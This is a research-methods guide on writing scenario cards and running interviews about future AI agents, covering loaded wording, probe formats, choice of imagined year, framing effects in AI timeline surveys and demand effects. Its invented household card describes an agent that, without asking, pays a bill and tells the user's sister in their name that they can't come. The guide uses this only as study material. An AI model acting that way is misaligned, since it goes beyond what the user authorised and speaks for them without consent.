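> It is 2036. **Like most families**, you have **finally** handed the chores over to **Haven**, your **trusted** household agent. Overnight, Haven spotted a **forgotten** dental bill, moved **£400 from your savings** to pay it **before the dentist could add a fee**, and booked your next check-up. It also noticed **how tired you have been**, so it wrote your sister a **kind** note to say you can't come on Sunday. You wake to **a clear day**. **How does it feel to have Haven looking after you?**

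| Phrase | Effect on the reader | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Like most families", "finally" | Refusing the agent would seem odd | State how the agent reached the home |
| "Haven", "trusted", "kind" | The verdict comes before the evidence | Call it "an agent" and cut the adjectives |
| "forgotten", "before the dentist could add a fee" | The reader was careless and the agent came to the rescue | Report only the payment |
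| "£400 from your savings" | Readers without savings are looking at someone else's life | Use £40 from the account |
| "how tired you have been" | The agent gets a good motive, and the claim may be false | Leave the reason open |
| "a clear day" | The story has a happy ending | End when the reader finds out |
| "looking after you" | An answer has to start from the idea of care | Ask what the reader does next |

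A hostile writer could steer just as hard with "drained your account" and "posing as you". The rewritten card avoids both:

> It is a Tuesday in March 2036. Last year your bank gave every customer an agent that can pay bills, book appointments and send messages. Overnight, without asking you, yours paid a £40 dental bill from your account, booked your next check-up and told your sister, in your name, that you can't come on Sunday. You find out at breakfast. You can cancel the check-up, and the bank refunds payments made in error. What do you do next?

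The card leaves open what the reader does and why the agent wrote to the sister. Some readers will assume a calendar clash, and others will think the agent made up an excuse. This gap is useful because the interviewer can ask about it. A gap that the writer didn't intend only adds differences between answers that nobody can explain.

No wording is neutral, and this card's wording still influences readers in two places. The words "It did not ask you first" draw attention to permission. The researcher keeps them because readers who think the agent asked would be responding to a different story, but can no longer report that people raised permission unprompted. The promise of a refund will reduce worry about lost money, so the researcher can't use this card to measure how common that worry is.

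### Choosing the form

| Form | Household version (invented) | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The card above | It is cheap to change, and everyone gets the same words | It relies on reading and imagination |
| Story cards | Six short picture stories, each with a different agent | People can compare many futures in an hour | They spend little time on each |
| Letter | The bank's letter announcing the agent | It arrives among ordinary post and shows who is behind the technology | It suits only events that someone would write about |
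| Film | Five minutes at the breakfast table | It shows faces, voices and timing | It is slow to make, and viewers judge the actors |
| Mock-up | A phone screen listing the night's actions | People can point to what they dislike | Talk may drift to the layout |
| Acted situation | A researcher speaks as the agent while the participant makes tea | The participant has to respond on the spot | It needs a room, a cast and rehearsal |

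Text is the sensible default, and a more elaborate form should be used only when it is worth the extra time and money. Olson's four films and 11 interviews took 30 weeks. A realistic letter costs little more than a card, but one of Luria and Candy's recipients said at least two letters had completely fooled them for several minutes. This is harmless if the letter is about an imaginary child, but a convincing letter about access to someone's real bank account could frighten them, so the envelope should also contain a note explaining the study.

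A study can start with a simple form and move to a more elaborate one. "Speed dating", which Scott Davidoff and others introduced in 2007, is named after events where single people have a series of short meetings and learn little about any one person but a good deal about what they want. Participants in a speed-dating study likewise sample many possible futures briefly. The team, at Carnegie Mellon, first learned from storyboards that parents didn't want a home that took over their role. It then used acted scenes to find out what role the home could have.

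These scenes are user enactments, in which participants act out loosely scripted situations in a mock-up of a future place. The team built its smart home in a conference room from white foam board, with appliances drawn on a whiteboard and sticky notes for screens. In the scene about the stranded child, the participant pretends to cook while a researcher playing their spouse calls their real mobile phone, says work will run late and hangs up before they can argue. The script uses the real names of the participant's children.

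Acting can produce ideas that weren't in the script. When the home mentioned that a football kit was clean and in the dryer, almost every parent said that it should tell the child instead. The team had been thinking about reminders for parents, but these parents wanted help teaching children responsibility. Odom, Zimmerman and Forlizzi (2016), in *Engaging Teens in Dialogue on Potential Technological Futures with User Enactments*, used the method with 14 teenagers and five scenarios in a mock bedroom. Enactments are less suited to technology that stays in the background, such as an agent that does most of its work while people are asleep, because a scene has to draw attention to it.

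### Familiar experience and real consequences

The designer James Auger argues that a speculation needs a "perceptual bridge", a link to something the audience already knows. *Spook the Machine* (Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) summarises the warning behind this idea, that speculation without such a link drifts into unproductive fantasy. DietMon made the link with glasses, text messages and microchips, which viewers had at least heard of. The household card makes it with the dentist, the sister and breakfast. The link can't guarantee realistic answers, but it gives participants experience to reason from, such as knowing what it is like when a relative speaks for them, which most do.

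Elsden, Chatting and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Speculative Enactments* that a session needs consequence as well as familiarity, meaning that something in it should matter to participants outside the research. They object that people watching a film experience only the film, and that people in a user enactment are arguably playing along.

Their clearest example is Metadating, a real speed-dating evening held in December 2014 for 11 single people. In the week before, each person filled in a paper profile with data about themselves, which they then discussed over 28 four-minute dates. They had to decide which numbers made them attractive and defend those choices to a stranger. One couple who met there were still together when the paper appeared. In another project, two engaged couples met a researcher playing a "wedding datagrapher" and chose what data to record at their own weddings. The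 researchers then printed each couple's story in a brochure.

Metadating showed how people behaved when they dated with data, which an interview asking for their opinions would not have done. But that behaviour is evidence about the present. Elsden and colleagues say they weren't forecasting or testing a product, and we can learn little about other people from 11 volunteers for a data-themed dating night. The volunteers also had something at stake mostly because they were dating, which would have mattered to them even without the data.

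The household study can use the same idea with little extra work. Each participant picks a real message they have been putting off. The researcher, playing the agent, drafts it, and the participant decides whether to send, edit or delete it. Only the participant can send it, because the recipient never agreed to join a study. In an invented session, the retired bus driver, who was relaxed about the card, rewrites every line of a message to his daughter. Both his answer to the card and his behaviour with the message are worth reporting, and neither invalidates the other.

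### AI-generated images

Image generators let people see a future they have just described, without anyone having to draw it. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) used one with six people with disabilities who need help at meals, to explore how a robot might assist them in a restaurant. Storyboards normally involve sketching, which might have excluded these participants, so the researchers built a tool that turned spoken descriptions into pictures in 30 to 45 seconds. Each participant made a six-panel story about a meal and then went through nine moments in it, while a researcher asked what the robot was doing and why.

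The conversations became very specific. One participant corrected the robot's colour to "black not white". Another wanted red, yellow and green lights to show her what it was about to do, and thought that a human aide should be able to correct its mistakes. The written booklets in New Delhi produced far less detail about imagined devices. Speech and pictures probably helped, but so did having a researcher in the room for over an hour. Participants had seen a picture of a particular robot arm at the start, which may have narrowed what they imagined.

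Kashyap and colleagues analysed only what people said, not the pictures, because an image model can add things nobody mentioned and leave out things people did mention. One participant also had trouble seeing the pictures.

*Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the additions and omissions. At a science museum in Japan, 31 people in eight groups imagined future cities with digital signs. Each group started from a ready-made picture. Facilitators turned the discussion into instructions for an image generator, showed the group the result and repeated this two to four times in about half an hour.

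The pictures included drones and butterflies that nobody had asked for. Some additions were useful, such as half-transparent signs that gave one participant the idea of showing information without spoiling the view. The omissions are more worrying. In one group, several people wanted signs to help in disasters, and the facilitator put this in the instructions. But the picture mostly showed one person's idea, roads that work as signs, and the group went on to discuss roads. A participant who couldn't find the park they had talked about asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" The recording contains nothing more from that person. The group never decided to drop the park, but a researcher who looked only at the final picture wouldn't learn that anyone had wanted it.

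The study can't show that the images caused this, because every group used them and conversations drift anyway. The first author, who led the analysis, had suspected during the workshop that images narrowed the discussion, then looked for counterexamples and found some, such as the interest in disaster warnings coming back as a proposal for live traffic guidance.

Another group proposed displays on bridges, roads and guardrails, then disliked the picture of the result. "I would not want to go to a place like this," one person said. The proposals had seemed attractive one at a time, and showing them together is a real strength of pictures. But another member thought the city looked full of crime and wanted brighter, more natural light, so some of the dislike may have been a reaction to the image generator's style.

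In the household study, each participant therefore describes the kitchen screen or the agent in words before seeing a picture, and the researcher writes the description down. The participant then looks at a software-generated picture, and the researcher asks what is wrong, what is missing and what the participant hadn't thought of. The researcher records the last answer in a separate column because those ideas came from the software. The researcher also keeps every instruction and every image, including rejected ones.

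### Testing the draft

Even a carefully written scenario can fail the first time it is used. In one Carnegie Mellon enactment, the smart home was meant to get a parent and children talking by teaching them French while they cooked together. The parent took over as teacher, the children hated it and the conversation stopped. Elsden and colleagues tried out their wedding materials in 12 interviews before showing them to the two couples. A card needs less testing, but half a dozen people who won't be in the study should see it first.

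The most informative test is to take the card away and ask the reader to retell the story. Anything they add fills a gap in the text, and anything they leave out may be unnecessary. The researcher can then ask which words led to their answer. If several people point to a word unrelated to the research question, the researcher should cut it.

Another test is to replace the agent with a person, such as a brother-in-law who has the bank password. If readers object just as strongly, they are objecting to anyone acting without permission, and the researcher shouldn't report that as a fear of AI. Writing the card's opposite, as ContraVision did, also helps, while keeping every fact the same. If the gloomy version needs a new fact, such as a service breakdown, people will be judging that fact too, and the researcher should decide openly whether to include it.

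In the invented study, six people try the rewritten card. Four retell it with a calendar clash that isn't in the text, so the researcher gives the interviewer a follow-up question about the sister. Two spend most of their time complaining about their bank. The researcher changes "your bank" to "your phone company", but the next two readers complain about their phone company instead. The researcher then restores the bank and ends the interview with a new question, "Would it matter who had given you the agent?"

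## Choosing the imagined year

The card's opening line, "It is a Tuesday in March 2036", was not changed during these tests, although the researcher had picked 2036 only because it was ten years away. A different year would have produced a different study, because readers use the year to work out how much the world may have changed and how old they and their families will be. They may use these estimates without mentioning them.

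### What a year tells the reader

Suppose the nurse is 34 and has a six-year-old daughter. In March 2036 she will be 44, and her daughter will be 16 and may have her own agent. The retired bus driver is 71, so he will be 81. By then he may find phone calls hard, or his wife may have died. If he welcomes the agent, the researcher can't easily tell whether he likes the technology or dreads being 81 without help.

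The year also limits how much technical change seems believable. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel things from a viewpoint of its own, would exist by particular dates. The researchers' median estimates were 1% for the time of the survey, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. Most of these people would therefore find a scenario about an AI that can suffer unlikely if it were set in 2034 and quite plausible if it were set in 2100.

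Distance may also affect the kind of answer people give. Psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people picture distant events more abstractly than near ones. On this theory, someone with a dental check-up next week thinks about parking and an hour off work, while someone imagining a check-up in 2056 thinks about having healthy teeth. A near date on the household card should then bring out practical complaints, such as not knowing who to ring, and a far date should bring out principles, such as privacy.

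The support for this is rather indirect. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) cites a 2010 experiment in which people thought about the state of the environment in either one month or ten years. In the ten-year group, people's attitudes to the environment more closely matched their intentions to protect it. This fits the theory if people reason from their general values when they think far ahead, but the match doesn't measure how abstractly they pictured the future. Luria and Candy's letters differed in more than their dates, so they can't settle the question.

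A researcher who wants detail should probably still prefer a near date, since participants can draw on homes, jobs and relatives they already know. But some concerns won't come up, because people sometimes place the AI futures they fear 100 to 200 years away and have no reason to mention them when a card is set in 2036.

### A date or a delay

For someone interviewed in March 2026, "in March 2036" and "in ten years" refer to the same time, but experiments on money suggest that people may not treat them the same way.

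These experiments measure discounting, the tendency to value a reward less because it comes later. Someone who prefers £100 today to £120 in a year is discounting the later sum by more than a sixth. In *Four score and seven years from now*, Read, Orsel and colleagues (2004) ran four experiments that described the wait either as a delay, such as "in 6 months", or as a calendar date. People discounted more when they saw the delay. The researchers call this the date/delay effect. The published version (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005) describes the discount rates for dates as "markedly lower".

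The wording also changed how the discount grew with time. When people saw dates, they discounted at a constant rate. If the rate is *r*, a reward of £100 in *t* years is worth 100/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, and each extra year removes the same share of its value. When they saw delays, their answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, for which a common formula is 100/(1 + *kt*). If *k* is 0.2, the first year of waiting removes about 17% of the value, but the tenth removes only about 7% of what is left. So people who see delays are especially impatient about the near future.

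Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date/delay effect in temporal discounting*, call the effect quite robust and note that researchers have replicated it many times. Its cause is less certain. The usual explanation is that a date feels closer than a delay of the same length, but *From Distance to Ambiguity Perception* (2026) points out that the evidence for this comes almost entirely from short delays, and proposes that perceived ambiguity also plays a part.

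A third way to state the time is by the participant's own age. In a later paper, Read and Frederick describe research over longer horizons in which people discounted less when the wording was "when you are 45" than when it gave a number of years. If the same holds for imagined technology, a date should make the household agent matter more to participants than "in ten years" would, and "when you are 81" might do so too. This is a guess, because choosing between two sums of money is very different from saying what worries you about an agent. Stating someone's age also invites them to talk about ageing.

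As a study goes on, a fixed date gets closer, while a delay stays the same length but points to a later year. If the researcher repeats the household study in 2029, "March 2036" will be seven years away and "in ten years" will mean 2039, so neither wording will give a clean comparison with the first round.

### Asking when something will happen

A researcher who wants to learn what participants expect can also ask them to name the year themselves. The best evidence on how to word this question comes from surveys of AI researchers.

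For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked about the prospect of unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how likely this was within given numbers of years (the fixed-years question). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities question). This design is called a split-sample experiment. A difference between the two groups' answers is a framing effect, a change caused by how the question is presented.

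The fixed-years group put an even chance 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues got these figures by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same gap in the raw answers, so the curve fitting is unlikely to have caused it.

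| What the question fixed | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% chance |
| Within 20 years | 30% chance |
| Within 40 years | 50% chance |
| 10% chance | 5 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years |

The dates given for a 10% and a 50% chance are both twice as far away when the question fixes the years and asks for probabilities as when it fixes the probabilities and asks for years. These respondents work with probabilities for a living and were answering about their own field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the 2016 round of the survey, describes the two forms as logically equivalent and reports that the choice of form affected the answers to every forecasting question. The effect appeared again in the 2022 round.

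Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. They don't explain the gap. Respondents may take the years in the question as a hint about the sensible range, in which case a list running up to 40 years would make 20 seem early.

The forecasts are now dated, but the experiment on wording is still relevant. Grace and colleagues repeated the figures in the journal version of October 2025. That same month, the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, listed a further round from 2024 with results "coming soon". The 2023 answers still seem to be the latest published.

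Changing how the event was described had an even larger effect. Another group of respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

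Readers of the survey mostly saw the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited it and found seven that gave either forecast, six of which gave only the forecast for tasks. Adamczewski also notes that when answers depend so much on wording, one might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. That is a good reason for people running a probe to ask participants what they have in mind when they name a year.

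In their survey on subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues also gave some people fixed dates and others fixed probabilities, and the two forms produced very different answers about the far future. The median member of the public gave a 60% chance by 2100 when the question fixed the date, but the median year for a 90% chance was 2075 when it fixed the probability. However, when they fitted curves to the answers, they found no significant difference between the two forms in the median forecasts.

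This is probably partly because nobody could answer "never" in the fixed-probability form. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts too early. A separate question asked how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, and the public's median answer was 25%. Anyone who believes that puts the chance of AI ever having it at 75%, so they can't consistently name a year in which the chance reaches 90%, though the form required one.

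The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that avoided the problem by asking two questions. In April and May 2026, it asked a panel of experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, meaning roughly an AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. It then asked what year that would happen, if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so reporting that "experts expect it in 2050" leaves out their doubt about whether it will happen before 2100.

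The household study can use the same two steps without the percentages. The interviewer first asks, "Do you think most homes in this country will ever have an agent that pays bills without asking?" and asks "Roughly when?" only if the person says yes. The cleaner might say, "Never, not round here," but would have given a year if the interviewer had asked only for one.

### A condition in place of a date

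For some subjects, timing is a distraction. Pauketat and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, analysed answers from 2,401 people in nationally representative US surveys in 2021 and 2023. The questions concerned a future world in which AI sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences, is already widespread. Without having to say when any of this would happen, respondents predicted whether people in that world would exploit AIs' labour, treat them cruelly or use them in research. They also predicted whether AI welfare would matter, whether anyone would campaign for AI rights and whether reducing AI unhappiness would be important. On average, their expectations were mixed.

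The condition allows people who disagree about the timing to discuss the same world. Suppose the survey had asked how people would treat sentient AIs in 2035. Someone who thinks sentience will take another century would have had to answer about AIs they didn't expect to exist by then, and their answer would have been hard to tell apart from that of someone who expected sentient AIs to exist and nobody to be cruel to them. The condition also keeps the same wording and meaning from one round to the next. "In ten years" would have meant 2031 in 2021 and 2033 in 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two years.

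But one respondent may still imagine sentient AIs in a society like today's and another in a distant civilisation, and their predictions about cruelty will partly reflect that choice. The survey also doesn't measure whether people think such a world is likely, so a newspaper reporting "Americans expect AIs to be exploited" would need to add "if AIs become sentient". A researcher using a condition should therefore ask about likelihood separately, and ask at the end what year people had in mind.

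The condition has to be precise. "Once AI can do this job" might mean that a laboratory has built such an agent, that the neighbours have one or that the participant's bank no longer offers anything else. The confusion among AI researchers about occupations suggests that telling participants to consider only what is feasible may not be enough. If the study is about living with an agent in the home, it is safer to describe the agent as already there.

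### How quickly a date goes stale

Forecasts about AI can change faster than a researcher can finish a study. In "AI 2027", a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so 2027 looked too early. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts.

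Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only an even chance of it before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was a new estimate, from the evaluation group METR, of how much faster the AI company Anthropic was making progress. From that estimate they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

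Someone who accepts the November forecast will picture 2036 as a world where machines have been doing most office work for years. Someone who agrees with the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will expect that change around 2050. The two forecasts' definitions of the change are not quite the same, but their dates are far enough apart that a household card dated 2036 could seem quaint to the first reader and ambitious to the second.

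Most participants won't follow these forecasts, and the public's picture of the future seems to change slowly. In 2025 and again nine months later, the same panel survey asked how important AI would be by 2040. On its ten-level scale, 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 means a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. A few months' delay between interviews probably won't change ordinary people's answers much.

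A larger worry is that participants will misjudge what AI can do by the imagined year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) underestimated AI progress the most. If participants still underestimate it, they will imagine a 2036 agent that is less capable than the real one. Their fears may then be too mild, or may concern mistakes that agents no longer make by that year.

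### The household card in four forms

Only the opening of the card needs to change. The overnight payment, the check-up and the message to the sister stay as they are.

| Form | Opening of the card | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Near date | "It is a Tuesday in March 2028. Last year your bank gave every customer an agent…" | A company or regulator has to decide something soon, and needs practical objections |
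| Far date | "It is a Tuesday in March 2056. Last year your bank gave every customer an agent…" | The study is about children's lives or large changes in society |
| Delay | "It is a Tuesday ten years from now. Last year your bank gave every customer an agent…" | The researcher repeats the study and wants the same horizon each time |
| Condition | "Your life is as it is today, except that your bank has given every customer an agent. It makes no more mistakes than a careful relative would. It is a Tuesday…" | The study is about reactions to a particular ability, whenever it arrives |

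The bus driver might respond to the near date with "I'd want a number to ring," and to the far date with "I'll be over a hundred. Ask my grandson." He would treat the delay much like the present until the interviewer asked how old he will be, and then he would go quiet and talk about his wife. He might respond to the condition with "If it's as good as my daughter, fine. But my daughter asks first." This last answer is the most useful for a study of what an agent should be allowed to do, because his age and his doubts about the technology no longer distract him from that question.

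The condition has its own drawbacks. The promise about mistakes will reduce worry about them, as the promised refund already does. An agent also could not realistically reach every bank customer and change nothing else. For example, the bus driver's fear that the council will cut his wife's care visits assumes that the council has had time to notice he has an agent.

The researcher therefore uses the condition on the card and in the question about what people want in their own homes, but keeps 2036 in the question about what they want for the country. To ask what they expect, the researcher uses the two-step question. At the end, the interviewer asks, "What year were you picturing?" and writes the answer next to the interview date. One invented participant, asked this after a long complaint about the message to the sister, looks surprised and says they were picturing the current year.

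## Running the interview

The interviewer asks "What year were you picturing?" last because participants who hear it early will start thinking about dates. Other questions can also influence later answers, so their order needs as much planning as their wording.

### A plan for 45 minutes

| Minutes | Stage | What the interviewer asks | A leading version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Introduction | "Is there anything you'd like to know before we start?" | "Ready to help us design a better assistant?" |
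| 3–8 | First associations | "What comes to mind when you hear 'AI agent'?" Then: "Who deals with bills, appointments and messages in your home?" | "How do you feel about AI taking over at home?" |
| 8–10 | The probe | The interviewer reads the card aloud and hands over a copy. "Tell me when you're ready." | "Most people find this one quite realistic." |
| 10–16 | Free reaction | "What do you do next?" | "Would you complain to the bank?" |
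| 16–26 | Hopes and fears, five minutes each | "What, if anything, would you hope for from an agent like this?" "What, if anything, would worry you about it?" | "How would it make your life easier?" "How would you cope with losing control of your money?" |
| 26–33 | Preferences | "If it were up to you, what would an agent do in your home, and what would it leave alone?" Then the same for the country in 2036 | "Which jobs would you be happiest to hand over?" |
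| 33–38 | Likelihood | "Do you think most homes in this country will ever have an agent that pays bills without asking?" If yes: "Roughly when?" | "How soon will everyone have one?" |
| 38–45 | Debriefing | "What do you think this study is trying to find out?" | "You could tell we weren't selling anything, couldn't you?" |

The interviewer has to ask for first associations before showing the card because participants can't report afterwards what they would have thought without it. The invented cleaner says that "AI agent" makes her think of the recorded voice on the council's phone line, which never understands her. If she then dislikes the agent on the card, the researcher knows that the phone line may be part of the reason.

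Half the participants, chosen using a shuffled list, talk about hopes first, and the rest start with fears. The interviewer asks about likelihood later, because people who have just judged what is likely may leave out hopes and fears they consider far-fetched. These questions return to things the participant has already mentioned: "You said it might tell your sister about your drinking. How likely do you think that is?" The nurse answers, "Not very. I'd still want it banned." She might not have mentioned this fear if the interviewer had asked about likelihood first.

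Participants rewrite the card during the preference stage. The message-drafting exercise and the pictures take up the remaining 15 minutes before the debriefing. In the debriefing, the interviewer asks the questions about the year and about who supplied the agent, then explains which parts of the card the researcher made up and lets participants correct or withdraw their answers.

### Follow-up questions

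| The participant's reaction | Neutral follow-up | Leading follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "It's a bit much." | "What do you mean by 'a bit much'?" | "Creepy, you mean?" |
| "That's handy." | "Which part?" | "So you'd use one?" |
| "It cancelled on my sister." | "Why do you think it did that?" | "Do you think it lied to her?" |
| "I don't know." | "That's fine. What would you want to find out first?" | "But if you had to choose?" |
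| Silence | Wait, then: "What are you thinking?" | "Is it the money that bothers you?" |

The neutral versions mostly repeat the participant's own words or ask for more detail, while the leading ones offer a feeling or reason that the participant can simply agree with.

Even a gentle follow-up question can change a study's findings. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of its Claude model interviewed 80,508 Claude users. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many people first talked about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some who had wanted AI to handle their emails said they wanted more time with their families.

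Anthropic treats the later answer as the underlying hope. It may well be, but the follow-up assumes that a deeper hope exists, and time with family is a respectable answer to almost any such question. The household researcher therefore records the answers before and after a follow-up separately. The magic-wand question also assumes that people want AI to do something for them. Only 1% of respondents described no such wish, but they were all Claude users, so most would probably have named one even without that assumption. The words "if anything" in the household questions make it easier to say "nothing".

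### When to introduce the future

Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues describe a full session in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025). They met ten professional designers one at a time, in person or online, for an average of 54 minutes. After a briefing, each designer thought aloud while working through 21 story cards about a team making a hiking app with the help of an AI agent called Idy. Many cards had part of the story on the front and a question on the back, such as what Idy could do for a designer who was stuck. Some also had a flap hiding the researchers' own suggestion, which participants read and criticised only after giving their answer. After the cards, participants filled in a worksheet to sum up their thoughts and go beyond the story, and the session ended with a debriefing.

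The flap is a good idea because it protects the participant's first answer to each card. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues labelled every remark with its card number and marked it as an answer or a critique, so readers can see which ideas came before the researchers' suggestion. But after opening a few flaps, participants know what sort of answer the researchers had in mind, and this may influence their answers to later cards. Several questions, like the magic-wand one, also assume that people want the AI's help, and eight of the ten designers already had a positive attitude to AI. Nobody used a version with the suggestions visible from the start, so the study can't show how much the flaps helped.

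Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, asked about the future only at the end of their interviews with 12 scientists, which they held at lab benches or field sites where possible. They began by asking how the scientists used AI, and did not define the term. Most talked about ChatGPT and similar programs, but some nuclear fusion researchers meant older software that their own organisation had built to classify data. The scientists then described what kept them from using AI in physical work. One neuroscientist feared that an AI's mistake during surgery could kill a rat he had spent months training.

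Each scientist sketched an ideal AI assistant in the last 15 to 20 minutes of the interview. The sketches mostly dealt with problems they had just described, such as forgetting a step or losing track of an experiment in another room. Hou and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for tools that would suit real laboratories. But someone who has spent half an hour discussing present difficulties may find it harder to think of anything unrelated to them. To get the scientists thinking beyond text chat, the interviewer described someone sending ChatGPT a photograph of a computer's circuit board and asking it to find a particular pin. The researchers chose an example from outside the scientists' fields and gave it only after the discussion of difficulties, but they accept that it may still have influenced the sketches.

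The household card comes much earlier because the researcher wants reactions to a fixed story. Participants who have just spent half an hour complaining about bills might treat the agent as the solution. Five minutes on who does what at home is probably enough to remind them of relevant experience. This is a judgement, since neither study tried more than one order.

### Fixed questions or a conversation

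In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads the same questions in the same order and adds nothing. This makes answers easy to compare and lets another researcher repeat the study. But if the nurse calls the card "a bit much", the interviewer can't ask what she means. A semi-structured interview allows follow-up questions, but one participant may get four about the sister and another none, so a count of people who worried about messages would partly measure what the interviewer found interesting.

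Open interviews also leave some questions unanswered. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews to study productivity, and 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of how AI had affected theirs. They may have noticed no effect, or noticed one and not mentioned it. Anthropic recommends checking the findings with structured surveys that ask directly.

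The household interview has fixed main questions and a printed list of follow-ups, and the interviewer marks which follow-ups they use. They may also improvise one at each stage, since an unexpected remark is sometimes the best part of a session. If the researcher wants to report how many people hold a view, the interviewer has to ask everyone about it.

### One person or a group

Group interviews are cheaper, and participants can question and remind one another. If the nurse says she would ring her sister, someone else may remember a row over a message that a husband sent from his wife's phone. But in a 45-minute session, four people get about ten minutes each. Dividing the 24 participants into fours would also give only six separate conversations, and each person's answers would depend on what others in the group had said.

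The evidence on group pressure is old, and little of it concerns imagined technology. In experiments Solomon Asch published in 1951, people went along with the rest of a group even when its answers were obviously wrong. Kirchler and Davis found in 1986 that members with higher status changed their opinions less often during group decisions. A group's final view of the household agent may therefore be mainly the view of its most confident member. Discussion among people who already agree also tends to make their views more extreme (group polarisation), so mildly worried participants could leave very worried.

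These pressures may be weaker when people are discussing their own homes, because nobody else in the group can correct them about their own families. But they may also be stronger, because the agent is imaginary and people have no facts to check the group's opinion against.

Individual sessions are better for learning what each person hopes and fears. A group makes sense when the researcher wants to see how people decide together, such as how the nurse and her sister would agree on what the agent may send. Even then, each person should answer alone first, as the viewers in the ContraVision study did. The researcher can then see who changed their mind during the discussion.

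### When participants try to please

A demand effect occurs when participants' guesses about what the researcher wants change their answers. Many participants try to help the study succeed, while a few resent the researcher and try to prove them wrong.

*Yours is Better!* (2012), a study by Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues in Bangalore, India, shows how large the effect can be. They interviewed 250 auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute, all men. In the first experiment, 200 of the 450 men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said she was trying to improve video players and that one of the phones used "my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

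One interviewer was an Indian graduate student who had grown up in the neighbourhood. The other was a white graduate student from abroad, who needed the local interviewer to translate for the drivers.

| Interviewer and participants | Preferred the interviewer's video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with translator; drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Local; drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
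| Foreign; students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local; students | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 103 | 41 | 56 |

Overall, people preferred the interviewer's video to the other by about 2.5 to one. Among drivers who spoke to the foreign interviewer through a translator, the ratio was five to one. In this experiment, the difference between the two interviewers could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse, cutting its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90 and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video as her own, only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad one. When the local interviewer claimed the bad video, 18 of 50 preferred it, and when the foreign interviewer claimed it, 27 did. Among students, who needed no translator, the number rose from 1 to 10 when the foreign interviewer claimed the bad video.

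Twenty-seven drivers chose the foreign interviewer's bad video and 19 chose the good one. That difference could be due to chance, but the rise from 4 to 27 is far too large for that. The study can't show how much of the rise came from her being foreign, from her higher status or from the presence of a translator. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, which may also have mattered.

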